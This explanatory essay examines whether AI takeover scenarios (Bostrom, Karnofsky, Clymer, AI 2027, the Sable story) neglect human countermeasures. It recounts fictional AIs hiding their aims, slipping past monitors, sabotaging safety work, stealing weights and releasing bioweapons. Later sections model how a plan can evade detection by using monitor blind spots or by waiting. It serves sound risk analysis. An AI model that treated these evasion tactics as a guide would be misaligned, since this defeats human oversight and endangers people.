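# Do AI takeover scenarios assume away human countermeasures?

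## The objection and the scenarios it is aimed at

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will. A takeover scenario is a detailed story of how that could happen, including who builds the AI, what it does, what people notice, and how the struggle ends. Philosophers, AI researchers and bloggers have written many of these stories, partly as forecasts and partly to make an abstract worry concrete enough to argue about.

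In most AI takeover scenarios people lose, and many readers have found the AI's victory too easy. They object that authors give the AI implausible speed, secrecy or weapons, and leave out what governments, companies and ordinary people would do to stop it. Defenders of the scenarios answer that a capable adversary plans around the defences it knows about and has many routes to choose from, and that institutions have often reacted late to dangers they could see.

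The AI in these scenarios is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend and would reject. Such aims arise during training, without anyone writing them in. Developers adjust a neural network's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs score well, and a system can score well for reasons they would dislike. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), one of the best-known scenarios, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain month by month. OpenBrain trains its model on written rules but cannot check whether the model has adopted them or has only learned to look as if it had.

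Most of the stories also involve a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). But a takeover also requires a decisive advantage, which is a lead in power large enough that no coalition of rivals could stop its holder. People disagree about how reliably intellect brings power. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to one chapter of Bostrom's book, quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis on this point. Bostrom had compared a future machine's standing towards people with a man's towards a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if the machine were more like an elephant, whose far bigger brain doesn't stop mice from getting along fine.

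### Countermeasures and the objection in premises

A countermeasure is anything people do to prevent, detect, stop, withstand or recover from a takeover attempt. One example of each:

- Prevent: governments require laboratories that synthesise DNA to check that they are not making anything known to be dangerous, which would deny an AI one route to a bioweapon.
- Detect: a company has weaker, more trusted models read what a stronger model writes and report anything suspicious.
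- Stop: operators trigger an emergency shutdown of the datacentres on which a suspect AI runs.
- Withstand: building owners install air filtration and germicidal ultraviolet lamps, so that an airborne pathogen spreads poorly.
- Recover: doctors and manufacturers mass-produce a treatment after an outbreak has begun.

With that vocabulary the objection can be put as an argument.

1. The AI in a takeover scenario succeeds only if human countermeasures fail.
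2. Real people facing such an AI would have some warning, some time and some means of acting.
3. The author gives no adequate reason why people with that warning, time and means would fail.
4. So the takeover is less probable than the scenario makes it look.

Premise 1 is close to true by definition, since control that people can still throw off is not lasting control. Premise 2 combines conditions that can occur separately, such as having warning and having the means to respond. The people in *AI 2027* get plenty of warning and lose anyway. In the Sable story, described below, people learn nothing until a plague has spread around the world, but then turn out to have considerable means to respond. Premise 3 is a claim about a particular text, so a critic has to support it separately for each story.

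The step to the conclusion is weaker than it looks, because an author's failure to give a reason does not show that no reason exists. If a reader thought takeover likely mainly because a story felt convincing, a gap in the story should lower that reader's estimate. If the reader has other grounds and takes the story as an illustration, the gap should lower the estimate much less. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take the second position about their own scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, they offer only the ending as a prediction. They compare this to playing the chess engine Stockfish, where a human cannot foresee the engine's moves but can easily foresee losing. A critic who wants to change their minds has to challenge that comparison, for instance by pointing out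 that chess gives both sides equal material, while a newly trained AI starts with almost no resources and runs in a building its opponents own.

The probability of a takeover is the probability that a misaligned AI attempts one, multiplied by the probability that countermeasures fail given the attempt. Except where countermeasures prevent attempts altogether, the objection concerns the second factor. Someone can therefore accept all of its premises and still think that misaligned AI is likely, or even that it will probably attempt a takeover.

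A takeover attempt could fail and still be catastrophic. In the Sable story, a tenth of the world's population, around 800 million people, dies within six months of the AI's first attack. Even if humanity had then found the culprit and won, the attack would still have been the worst disaster in recorded history. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain and one of the sharper critics of takeover stories, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that an AI's bioweapon would probably fail to wipe people out, but also says that a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous.

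### Three things "assuming away" can mean

Critics who say an author has assumed away human countermeasures may mean any of three faults, and a defence against one usually does not answer the others.

Some scenarios leave out the human response. The story goes from the AI's plan to its victory, and nobody tries the off switch. The way to answer the objection in these cases is to add the response and check whether the AI still wins. Often it will, because writers cut for length and may skip an off switch that the AI has already dealt with. The critic is right if the AI no longer wins once somebody in the story behaves sensibly.

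In other scenarios people do respond, but they lose because the author has given the AI an ability that beats whatever they try. This can be called stipulation. Adding more human effort to such a scenario doesn't change the outcome, because the ability is set high enough to overcome it. The argument has to be about whether an AI could plausibly have that ability by the given date, against defenders who also have advanced AI. Those are questions for experts in computer security, virology and engineering, and the author who stipulated the ability should provide the evidence for it.

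Foreclosure is different again, because the response would have worked once but something earlier in the story has ruled it out. People who could have unplugged the AI in autumn cannot do so two years later, when it runs the factories and advises the generals. Fighting back may well be hopeless by then, so complaining that nobody tries misses the point. The scenario's plausibility depends instead on whether the earlier event was likely, which tends to be a question about people, such as whether a board would vote that way or a president would turn down that treaty. These scenarios are still open to criticism, because people could have decided differently each time they closed off an option. The charge of sleepwalk bias, the tendency to predict disasters by underrating how people will react as danger becomes visible, is mostly aimed at those decisions.

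Much of the public argument consists of replies to an objection the critic didn't raise. For example, a critic who asks why nobody in the company voted to stop is told how clever a superintelligence would be. Another who doubts that any pathogen could kill nearly everyone is told how badly governments handled Covid.

### Five scenarios

The five scenarios below come up again and again in this dispute. They differ a lot in how much resistance they contain.

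| Scenario | What the AI does | What people do | How the response fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* (2014) | Improves itself, prepares in secret, then acts openly | Build the AI; could shut it down early on | Stipulation, with later resistance omitted |
| Karnofsky, Cold Takes (2022) | Hundreds of millions of human-level AIs coordinate and secure a base | Deploy AIs everywhere; shut down those they catch | Foreclosure, resting on stipulated coordination |
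| Clymer (2025) | Escapes its developer, sets great powers against each other, releases pathogens | Keep developing it under competitive pressure; fight each other | Foreclosure and stipulation |
| *AI 2027*, race ending (2025) | Hides its aims, designs a loyal successor, waits for trust, kills with bioweapons | Catch it, leak the evidence, debate a halt, vote to continue | Foreclosure, with a stipulated final attack |
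| Yudkowsky and Soares, Sable (2025) | Slips past its monitors, spreads, releases a plague, offers the cure | Supervise it carefully; mobilise everything against the plague | Stipulation first, then foreclosure |

Bostrom's version is the oldest of the five and the most abstract. As *Superintelligence 8* lays it out, it has four phases. Researchers build a "seed" AI that can help to improve itself. At some point the AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement, and an intelligence explosion follows, that is, a rapid run of improvements each of which speeds up the next. Then comes covert preparation, the period in which the AI gathers means for a takeover while appearing to behave well. In the last phase it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition. (Bostrom's examples of how it might do so include swarms of tiny machines built by nanotechnology.)

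People hardly appear in the final phase, so a critic can fairly call this an omission, but an earlier definition matters more. Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI seeking control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. By definition, then, an AI that has all six has outmatched the human response before the story begins. The definition is harmless, but the four phases do not settle whether any AI would reach that level while everyone else stood still.

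Bostrom was more careful about countermeasures than some of his readers. In his scenario, the AI hides its intentions because its programmers might otherwise shut it down, so shutdown is a real threat for as long as the hiding lasts. He also limits his conclusion to cases "in the absence of effective safety measures arranged by humans in advance" (quoted in Productivity Readers' blog summary, *Superintelligence*, 2020). Read strictly, the book describes what happens if countermeasures are missing and leaves whether they would work as a separate question.

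In his 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky set out to show that AIs could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. He considers what would happen if AIs with roughly human abilities all coordinated to overthrow humanity "for some weird reason". By defeat he means that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He sets aside why they would want to, which makes the essay unusually useful here because it isolates the probability that the objection is about.

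Its central step is a calculation. Suppose that training the first human-level AI takes about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computation used for training would then be enough to run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years. So the developer could run some 300 million copies for a year each, a workforce equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, and use their earnings to rent more machines.

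Karnofsky then takes up the off switch. If it became obvious that the AIs were hostile, he says, people could drastically cut their numbers by attacking or shutting down the few places that house most of the servers. The AIs therefore need a "headquarters", a property where they can safely run servers and factories. They might get one through human allies who rent it in their own names, through fake activity on a company's machines, or through military equipment they already operate. Once the headquarters is strong enough, governments hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries today. He answers the objection that there would be warning signs by saying that there probably would be some, but that revolutions also give some warning and then move fast.

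This is foreclosure, because shutdown works only until the headquarters exists. The difficulty is that hundreds of millions of AIs must first conspire without one of them giving the plan away, and the AIs that people would use to investigate must be in on it. Karnofsky openly assumes this coordination as the condition of his thought experiment. He offers several possible ways for the AIs to escape shutdown and judges that a large population of them would likely find one. The essay argues strongly that defeat is possible, but it gives much less help in estimating how likely the headquarters is to go unnoticed.

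Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, moved the genre closer to the present with *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025). In it, a fictional company, OpenEye, uses its model, U3, to automate its own research. U3 conceals its aims, gets copies of itself running outside the company's control, helps to bring about a war between the United States and China, and releases engineered pathogens. The war is a clever plot device because it turns the institutions best able to resist against each other. A critic could doubt that an AI could deceive two intelligence services into a war, a skill the scenario assumes, and could separately doubt that the company and its government would have let matters get that far.

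The objection that takeover scenarios leave out human countermeasures is harder to make against the race ending of *AI 2027*, because people in it catch the AI. By September 2027, a model called Agent-4 does most of OpenBrain's research. An older model, Agent-3, finds that Agent-4 gets better at some safety tasks when random noise is added to its workings, almost as if it had been spending effort on sabotage. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also flag thoughts about deception and takeover. The safety team writes a memo and asks the company to suspend the model. In October, a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign leaders hold summits to demand a pause.

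Then a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Its Chinese competitor is two months behind, and the evidence is circumstantial. Some quick fixes remove the warning signs without solving the problem. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to be loyal to Agent-4. In November the Chinese leader, frightened by what his own safety experts tell him, offers large concessions in return for a treaty. The American president refuses because the United States is winning. Over the next two years Agent-5 becomes the trusted adviser of most senior officials, and people willingly let it run a growing share of industry and the military. The American and Chinese AIs secretly make a deal and merge into a single system, Consensus-1. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen bioweapons, and drones hunt down the survivors.

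*AI 2027* says that December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control. Until about then, people can still shut the AI down, and Agent-5 decides against an open coup for that reason. The plot doesn't depend on superhuman persuasion either. *AI 2027* says it would make sense even if Agent-5 lobbied no better than a typical corporate lobbyist. The scenario also has a second ending, which branches off at the committee's vote, in which the company slows down and people stay in charge. It is therefore wrong to say that nobody in *AI 2027* resists. Critics have a stronger case against the vote and the refused treaty, and after those against the final attack, which does rest on stipulation. Buterin objects that, in that attack, the leading AI has godlike powers by 2030 while everyone else's defences have stayed about where they were.

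The Sable story, which fills the middle part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, begins with a fairly careful company, Galvanic. It has trained its new model, Sable, not to try to escape, and has systems watching for signs that it might. A note on the book's website, *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, explains that Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to give Sable a challenge, so that readers would not attribute its success to cynicism about AI companies.

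Galvanic runs Sable overnight on 200,000 processors to attack hard mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Sable thinks in strings of numbers, and within an hour its thinking has changed so much that the alarms, built around its earlier patterns, no longer go off. It holds back a proof of the hypothesis to avoid attention. It also repeats certain thoughts so that the next round of training will strengthen them in every later copy. Pleased with the results, Galvanic does that training and releases the model to corporate customers.

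In SuperSummary's account, the copies then coordinate to steal Sable's own weights, set up an unmonitored copy on 2,000 processors, gather money and human helpers, and sabotage rival AI projects. Sable designs a virus that feels like a mild cold but gives people, on average, twelve kinds of cancer about a month later. Existing drugs treat only eight of them. People respond energetically, using every available processor to run a smaller version of Sable that can propose a personal cure after an hour's work on a patient's genome. Researchers halve that time within a week. Robots take over the jobs of people who have died. These efforts put more of the world under Sable's management. Three years after its overnight run, Sable learns to redesign itself safely and becomes a superintelligence. People die either because it chooses to kill them or as a side effect of its industry, which boils the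 oceans to cool its reactors.

So people respond vigorously, but to the wrong enemy and with the real enemy's help, which is a form of foreclosure. This depends on the overnight run, which Scott Alexander, who helped write the rival scenario *AI 2027*, criticizes in his review for Astral Codex Ten. He objects to the "parallel scaling" technique, which makes Sable much smarter the more processors it uses at once. He considers it an extra, unjustified assumption that turns a gradual process with many competing AIs into one where a single AI goes from safe to dangerous in a night. If Yudkowsky and Soares think such a technique is likely, he writes, they should defend it, because it is their real disagreement with everyone else. If they don't, he sees no reason to include it except to rig the outcome.

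The charge is fair against the story as written, but it matters less if the plot works without the technique. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that its video version drops both parallel scaling and reasoning in raw numbers. Sable instead runs as many separate copies that think in text, much as current models do. The document concludes that a risky scenario does not necessarily need a major breakthrough in design. This answers part of Alexander's complaint, but a model that thinks in readable text is also easier to catch, and a retelling can still assume that nobody reads the relevant text.

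Yudkowsky and Soares put little weight on the details of their scenario. In *Resources for Part II*, they concede that a handful of individually plausible choices soon makes any particular path improbable, but maintain that many paths lead to the same outcome. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they add that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version, and could have let Sable jump straight to superintelligence. They are pessimistic about countermeasures for the same reason. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, they write that screening DNA orders and hardening the internet might add a little security, but a superintelligence would find a route nobody had blocked, perhaps by founding a religion or buying robots to build a secret laboratory. This is pure stipulation, since no list of defences could count against it. The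 only countermeasure they believe in is preventing such a system from being built, and their book ends by asking governments for a treaty to halt AI development worldwide.

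## Whether an AI could act faster than people can respond

Several of these stories depend on the AI acting faster than people can respond. Within an hour, Sable has developed beyond what its alarms can detect, and by mid-2028 the Agent-5 copies in *AI 2027* have experienced a century of their own history in six months. If an AI can finish before anyone reacts, the quality of the countermeasures hardly matters. Critics answer that the writers conflate three kinds of speed, and that an AI could be very fast in one and quite slow in another.

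### Thinking, improving and building

Thinking speed is how quickly an AI reads, writes and reasons compared with a person. Agent-5's century comes from this speed alone. In the notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume copies that think 200 times as fast as people, so each copy would do 100 years of thinking in half a year.

Improvement speed is how quickly the AI's abilities grow. *AI 2027* measures the part that comes from better algorithms with a "progress multiplier". With a multiplier of 1.5, a company improves its algorithms as much in one week as it otherwise would in a week and a half. The multiplier includes time spent waiting for experiments to finish, so it is much lower than the AI's thinking speed. At one point in the scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, but its algorithms improve only 4 times as fast as before.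 Roughly half of past AI progress came from adding computing power, which the copies don't supply, so the overall rate of progress only doubles.

Physical speed is how quickly the AI can change things outside a computer, for example by building a factory or shipping ore. In AI 2027, Agent-5 invents new medicines every week during the boom year of 2028, but the medicines still get through the American drug regulator at an "excruciatingly slow" pace.

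An AI that thinks 200 times faster does not necessarily act 200 times faster, and *AI 2027* mostly avoids equating the two. But thinking speed carries over almost fully to actions that stay inside computers, such as breaking into a network or moving money.

### Attack time and response time

An AI only has to be faster than the people trying to stop it. Start the clock at the first sign that somebody could notice. The attack outruns its countermeasures only if

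preparation still to do + execution < detection + decision + deployment.

Detection is the time until somebody recognises what the sign means, and deployment is the time it takes to put a countermeasure into effect. Execution ends when the countermeasure can no longer succeed, which may be long before anyone gets hurt. If the preparation leaves no noticeable sign, timing starts with the attack itself.

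Suppose an AI tries to build a secret site for its servers, like the headquarters in Karnofsky's essay. The first noticeable sign is an unusual order for electrical transformers. After the order, the AI needs 15 days for planning, 75 days for deliveries and construction, and 5 days to secure the site against a raid. Investigators need 40 days to notice, officials 20 days to decide, and engineers 10 days to cut the power. These times are invented for illustration.

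| Change to the example | Attack, in days | Response, in days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 + 5 = 95 | 40 + 20 + 10 = 70 | People stop it with 25 days to spare |
| The AI plans instantly | 75 + 5 = 80 | 70 | People stop it with 10 days to spare |
| The AI disguises the order, so the first sign comes 30 days later | 60 + 5 = 65 | 70 | People are 5 days late |
| Officials argue for 50 days | 95 | 40 + 50 + 10 = 100 | People are 5 days late |

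In this example, people would stop the AI even if it thought infinitely fast, but they might not if it used a false invoice or if a committee was slow to act. With different numbers, thinking speed could decide the outcome, but only if planning took up most of the attacker's time.

In *AI 2027*, people have enough time to stop the AI. The oversight committee votes only a month after the first signs of Agent-4's disloyalty, while people can still shut it down, but the committee decides to carry on.

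### The case for a slow physical world

In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist and science-fiction writer Shahin Kaveh (2026) complains that extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on the computer science but only two or three vague paragraphs on how the killing happens. He suspects that the writers imagine the whole physical world can be hacked like a computer, as if a superintelligence could copy global supply chains overnight. He argues that moving enough material around the planet to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and that nobody could prepare a synchronised worldwide attack without being caught.

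Kaveh also rejects the chess comparison that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on, because the physical world is full of friction and material bottlenecks. Chess has no equivalent of physical speed, one of the three speeds, which helps explain his objection. A chess move takes effect as soon as a player makes it, so thinking better is enough to win.

Kaveh's main target is *AI 2027*, but the word "overnight" doesn't describe that scenario. Its robots take about two years to spread, publicly and with governments' approval, so no one has to smuggle anything until the final attack. Friction also slows the people fighting back, since a country that needs a hundred million respirators depends on the same ports and factories as everyone else. His argument works best where the countermeasure is to switch off or destroy something, because that usually takes much less time than building it.

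Construction is currently much slower than software development. *Electricity is Emerging as the Next Constraint on America's AI Race* (International Business Times, 2026) describes AI development running up against the slower timetable of the energy system. *Everything in Tech Gets Faster. The Grid Doesn't* (2026), by the investor Peter Diamandis, draws on an interview with the energy investor Ramez Naam. It reports that connecting new power to the grid took 15 months twenty years ago, while anyone who applies in Texas today will wait until 2032. Manufacturers have sold their gas turbines seven years ahead. But Diamandis attributes the delay to "poles, wires, and permitting", and a frightened government can change permitting quickly. The Texas queue shows how fast Americans build under present rules, which is some way below the fastest possible pace.

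In 2024, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee made a related complaint about how quickly AI is expected to improve. In *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, published in Understanding AI, he recalls a scene from the film *The Imitation Game* in which Alan Turing has an idea in a bar, runs back to his machine and breaks the German codes within minutes. The real codebreakers refined their methods over months, and thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park. Lee sees the same kind of turning point in takeover stories when an AI reaches human level and begins to redesign itself. Bostrom had allowed for a leap to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days.

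Lee replied that AI had been helping to build AI for some time without any such moment. He counted more than 30 places where Meta used its own Llama models to filter or generate training data for Llama 3.1. The number of people credited still rose, from about 170 for Llama 2 to 736 for Llama 3.1. He expected coding agents to gradually take over 80, 90 or 95 per cent of the programming. Even if they eventually did all of it, he saw no reason for productivity to jump suddenly, because they would already have been doing most of the work.

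The arithmetic in that last step is wrong. If AIs do 80 per cent of a job instantly and people do the other 20 per cent at their old pace, the job goes 5 times as fast. At 95 per cent it goes 20 times as fast, and at 99 per cent 100 times. Most of the gain comes from the last few percentage points. A reader made much the same point in a comment on Lee's essay, arguing that self-improvement dominates only once the last human bottlenecks have gone. Lee's better argument is that faster programmers can't shorten some parts of the job, such as building datacentres and persuading specialists to provide data. Those parts limit how fast AI can improve even when no human writes code.

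The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this idea to the whole economy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate invention (new methods, such as large language models) from innovation (products that use them), adoption (a person's or firm's decision to use a product) and diffusion (its spread through the economy). Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect the large effects to take decades and reject the idea of a fast takeoff.

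Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference explain why adoption is slow. He contrasted the headline figure that 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI with an estimate that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. He compared this to the electrification of factories, which required firms to reorganise. Slow adoption also holds back innovation, because AI systems now have to learn by doing. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains that developers needed field trials to collect the data for training the next version.

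Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their position in 2026. Their list of essays, *At a glance*, includes one from June on why AI hasn't replaced software engineers "and won't", and one from August that uses two case studies to explain why AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. In November, the writer Richard Hanania granted in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted very fast improvement had clearly been correct. He found this made it even more puzzling that growth and job losses hadn't appeared.

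The diffusion argument is good evidence about how soon robots and AI managers will be widespread, and any takeover that depends on them can't happen before then. It is weaker against a takeover that doesn't, because an AI that breaks into a network doesn't have to wait for firms to choose to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe what they regard as the median outcome, and a median of several decades still allows some chance of much faster change. They consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, incoherent. Much of their disagreement with *AI 2027* is about whether such a thing will exist, so they give less attention to how quickly it could build factories if it did.

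### The robot build-up in AI 2027

Defenders of a fast scenario can accept that building factories is slower than improving software. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, distinguishes bottlenecks to AI progress, such as a shortage of computing power, from bottlenecks to automation, such as regulations and the time it takes to build a factory. If both hold, AI gets a little smarter, automates a little more of the economy, and repeats the cycle over decades. In *AI 2027*, smarter researchers overcome the first kind of bottleneck by getting more out of the same computers. Superintelligence therefore arrives while the physical economy still looks ordinary, and then starts removing the bottlenecks to automation.

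In the scenario, humans give the AI a great deal of help. In 2028 the United States and China, each afraid of the other's weapons, set up special economic zones where an AI acts as central planner and the usual rules don't apply. Investors put in trillions of dollars. Displaced workers build the factories, taking instructions from Agent-5 through their phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity goes into making more capacity, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. The zones' economy would double in about a year even without outside trade, and trade speeds this up.

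The main precedent is the Second World War, when countries converted car factories to make planes and tanks. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's scenario, the conversion to making robots goes about five times as fast, which they call a reasonable guess with a million superintelligences in charge, though they stress how uncertain they are. They also estimate how long a car factory takes to produce its own weight in cars. The Empire State Building weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. At the same weight per square foot, Tesla's Shanghai factory, with 4.5 million square feet, would weigh about 590,000 tons, and probably less because it is a low building. The factory makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons, so it produces its own weight in under five months.

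This calculation leaves out most of the supply chain. The steel, battery cells and chips come from other plants, which depend on mines and power stations, and all of these have to double for the economy to double. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer the worry about raw materials by supposing that the AIs will have found new mines and invented machines to mine the seabed by the time they need them. That may be so, but Kaveh could fairly say that this assumes what he doubts. The wartime comparison is also limited because those factories mostly switched to making machines that engineers already knew how to build.

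Overall economic growth in *AI 2027* speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude. An economy that now doubles every 20 years would then double in 20 ÷ 10^1.5 years, or about seven and a half months. Suppose robot production starts at a million a month at the end of 2028 and doubles every seven and a half to twelve months. By mid-2030 the zones would have added roughly 30 to 45 million robots, fewer than one for every hundred people. That could be a terrifying army, but it is hard to reconcile with a robot economy that has already filled "large parts of the ocean" by early 2030, unless the doubling time falls much further. *AI 2027* mentions more extreme possibilities, up to artificial algae that double twice a day, but only as something that might eventually happen.

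The build-up is quick mainly because people want it to be. Governments waive the rules and workers pour the concrete, and if they stopped in 2028, the robots would arrive much later. Critics who call the timetable physically impossible have a weaker case than those who doubt that two governments would agree to it. Armies in particular have reasons to adopt AI slowly.

### What the 2026 measurements cover

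METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in 2026 that the pace of AI progress had doubled. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many forecasters brought their dates forward in response, including the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Mowshowitz puts the chance that an AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent, which he presents as lower than the project's estimate. In July the project had also published a more hopeful scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, but Foster reports in *Automating Humanity's Doom* that its members still think the world is on course for the one in *AI 2027*.

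According to Dwarkesh Patel's summary in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks that if nobody slows down, there is a one in three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

None of this measures the speed of physical work. AI research mostly happens on computers that already exist, so its pace can double without physical construction getting any faster. Patel also asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. Slowing revenue growth is what one would expect if diffusion were the bottleneck, though revenue could also lag progress by a year or two.

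The measurements do bear on how long people take to respond. Christiano worries that methods of risk assessment and governance are too immature for people to notice when things start to go wrong. If models change substantially every few months, tests designed for the previous model may miss the signs, so problems may take longer to detect. That delay could give an AI more time to act even if it can't build anything quickly.

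### An AI that can wait

In December 2026 Alexander returned to the question in Astral Codex Ten's *How Could AI Kill All Humans?*. He points out that an AI that releases a plague tomorrow also kills the people who run the power stations, so its datacentres lose power and it shuts down. Unless it doesn't mind that, or can invent self-replicating machines to maintain the power supply, it first needs an industrial base that runs without people. An AI that wants to survive therefore can't act faster than it can build that base.

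Alexander answers that the AI "just waits". It behaves well while companies and armies replace their workers and soldiers with machines for their own reasons. He thinks this would happen faster than anyone expects, but his argument doesn't depend on that. He writes that robots outnumber people by "203X", or by "20X0" for sceptics. *AI 2027* describes the same strategy on a shorter schedule. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than speed, because it would lose almost nothing by starting to colonise space a few years late, while a rash move might let people stop it for good.

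If the AI can wait, most of what Kaveh and Narayanan say about freight and factories affects only when a takeover would happen. Their objection still counts against scenarios that end suddenly and forecasts of extinction by 2030. With each extra year, there is also more time in which someone might discover what the AI is planning, or a company might replace it with a newer model that has different aims. Rivals may also force the AI to act sooner. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs avoid this problem by striking a deal, but the scenario conveniently assumes that they can.

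The risk an AI takes by waiting depends on how people's suspicion of it changes over time. Suppose, again for illustration, that it has a 10 per cent risk each year of being exposed or replaced. Its chance of lasting ten years is then about 35 per cent (0.9^10). If the risk instead halves every year because people come to trust it, that chance is about 81 per cent. *AI 2027* assumes something like the second pattern, with people's confidence rising every week that passes without treachery. Critics who expect the risk to stay constant have to explain why people would keep looking for a problem after years in which nothing seemed to go wrong.

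## Hidden preparation and planning around human responses

Waiting helps an AI only if people don't discover its preparations. Critics think any plan big enough to defeat humanity would leave too many traces to stay secret. Defenders of the scenarios answer that an AI able to make such a plan would also know how people look for traces, and would choose its steps accordingly.

### Noticing, recognising and agreeing

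A trace of an AI's preparations helps people only if someone notices it, someone recognises it as part of a takeover attempt rather than a software bug or an ordinary crime, and the people with the authority to act agree to do so.

People in the scenarios fail at different stages of responding to the AI. Galvanic doesn't notice the change in Sable. The safety team in *AI 2027* notices the signs and has a good idea what they mean, but the committee doesn't agree to act. An AI needs people to fail at only one stage, so it doesn't need perfect secrecy if the evidence is confusing or the people who see it disagree.

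A programmer commenting in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* says that tech companies tend to catch ordinary bugs in their payment and sign-up pages, which they watch closely because faults there cost them money. Their coverage elsewhere can be very patchy. An AI preparing a takeover has no reason to reduce the company's revenue before it acts, so this monitoring might miss its preparations.

An AI's role can be hard to recognize even in a disaster that everyone notices. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) grades several kinds of incident by whether they would lead people to restrain AI development. A pandemic that somebody caused with an AI's help would shock the world, but proving that the AI had helped might be impossible. Researchers still haven't settled where Covid came from or where the 1918 flu began. An AI company could search its records for the conversations behind the pathogen,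 but this would help only if the company had kept them, the culprit hadn't spread the work over several accounts, and the company was willing to share what it found.

Agreement can fail even when everyone knows an AI was involved, because the same event can make people want more AI. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* predicts that a cyberattack on a power or water system would lead mostly to spending on AI for cyber defence. If new software let one drone beat ten older ones, many generals would see a reason to invest.

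### The arithmetic of exposure

The critics' point about traces can be put in numbers. Suppose a takeover needs n hidden steps, such as opening a bank account or renting a server, and each has a probability d of exposing the plan, independently of the others. The AI gets through one step unseen with probability 1 − d and through all of them with probability (1 − d)^n. The chance that people find out is therefore

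1 − (1 − d)^n.

If an AI's preparation takes 50 steps, each with an independent 2 per cent risk of detection, the chance that humans detect at least one step is about 64 per cent. With 200 steps, it is about 98 per cent. An AI could therefore hide each step very well and still probably be detected if its plan requires enough steps.

The steps are unlikely to be independent, though. One monitoring system may check all of them, so an AI that knows of a blind spot in that system can exploit it fifty times. The monitors may also be copies of the AI they are supposed to watch, as some would be in Karnofsky's essay. And noticing a sign of the AI's plan doesn't expose the plan until somebody recognises what the sign means. The invented figures below illustrate how much these complications matter.

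| Assumption about the 50 steps | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|
| A 2% risk at each step, all independent | 64% |
| The AI cuts the risk at each step to 0.2% | 10% |
| A 60% chance that the monitors can't see this kind of activity at all, and a 40% chance that the risk is 5% at each step | 37% |
| A 2% chance at each step that somebody notices a sign, but people recognise only a quarter of the signs | 22% |

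The possible blind spot cuts the chance of exposure from 64 to 37 per cent, even though the average risk per step stays at 2 per cent. Adding more steps barely raises that chance, because extra steps carry no risk of exposure if the monitors can't detect them.

Ambiguous signs are common in AI safety. In his December 2026 essay for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines researchers protesting that their probes have found worrying thoughts in a new model. Their colleagues reply that the probes always find worrying thoughts, and the company releases the model after six more weeks of safety work. The colleagues may be reasoning correctly. If a probe flags 90 per cent of disloyal models but also 30 per cent of loyal ones, and one model in ten is disloyal, a flagged model has only a 25 per cent chance of being disloyal. Flags from a second and a third probe would raise this to 50 and then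 75 per cent if the probes made independent mistakes. If the three probes always agreed, the chance would stay at 25 per cent. Weak signs can therefore add up to a strong case, but only if people have several quite different detection methods.

The AI also has some choice over how many steps it needs to hide. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* (2023) describes a takeover in which most of the preparation happens openly. An AI company plans its research with an AI adviser that it doesn't really understand and keeps secret to protect its lead. The adviser installs copies of itself in competitors' systems. It then recommends profitable robots and drones, which companies and armies gladly adopt. By the end, it also controls what human experts see on their screens and feeds them false information, as the Stuxnet computer worm did to Iranian technicians at the Natanz nuclear site.

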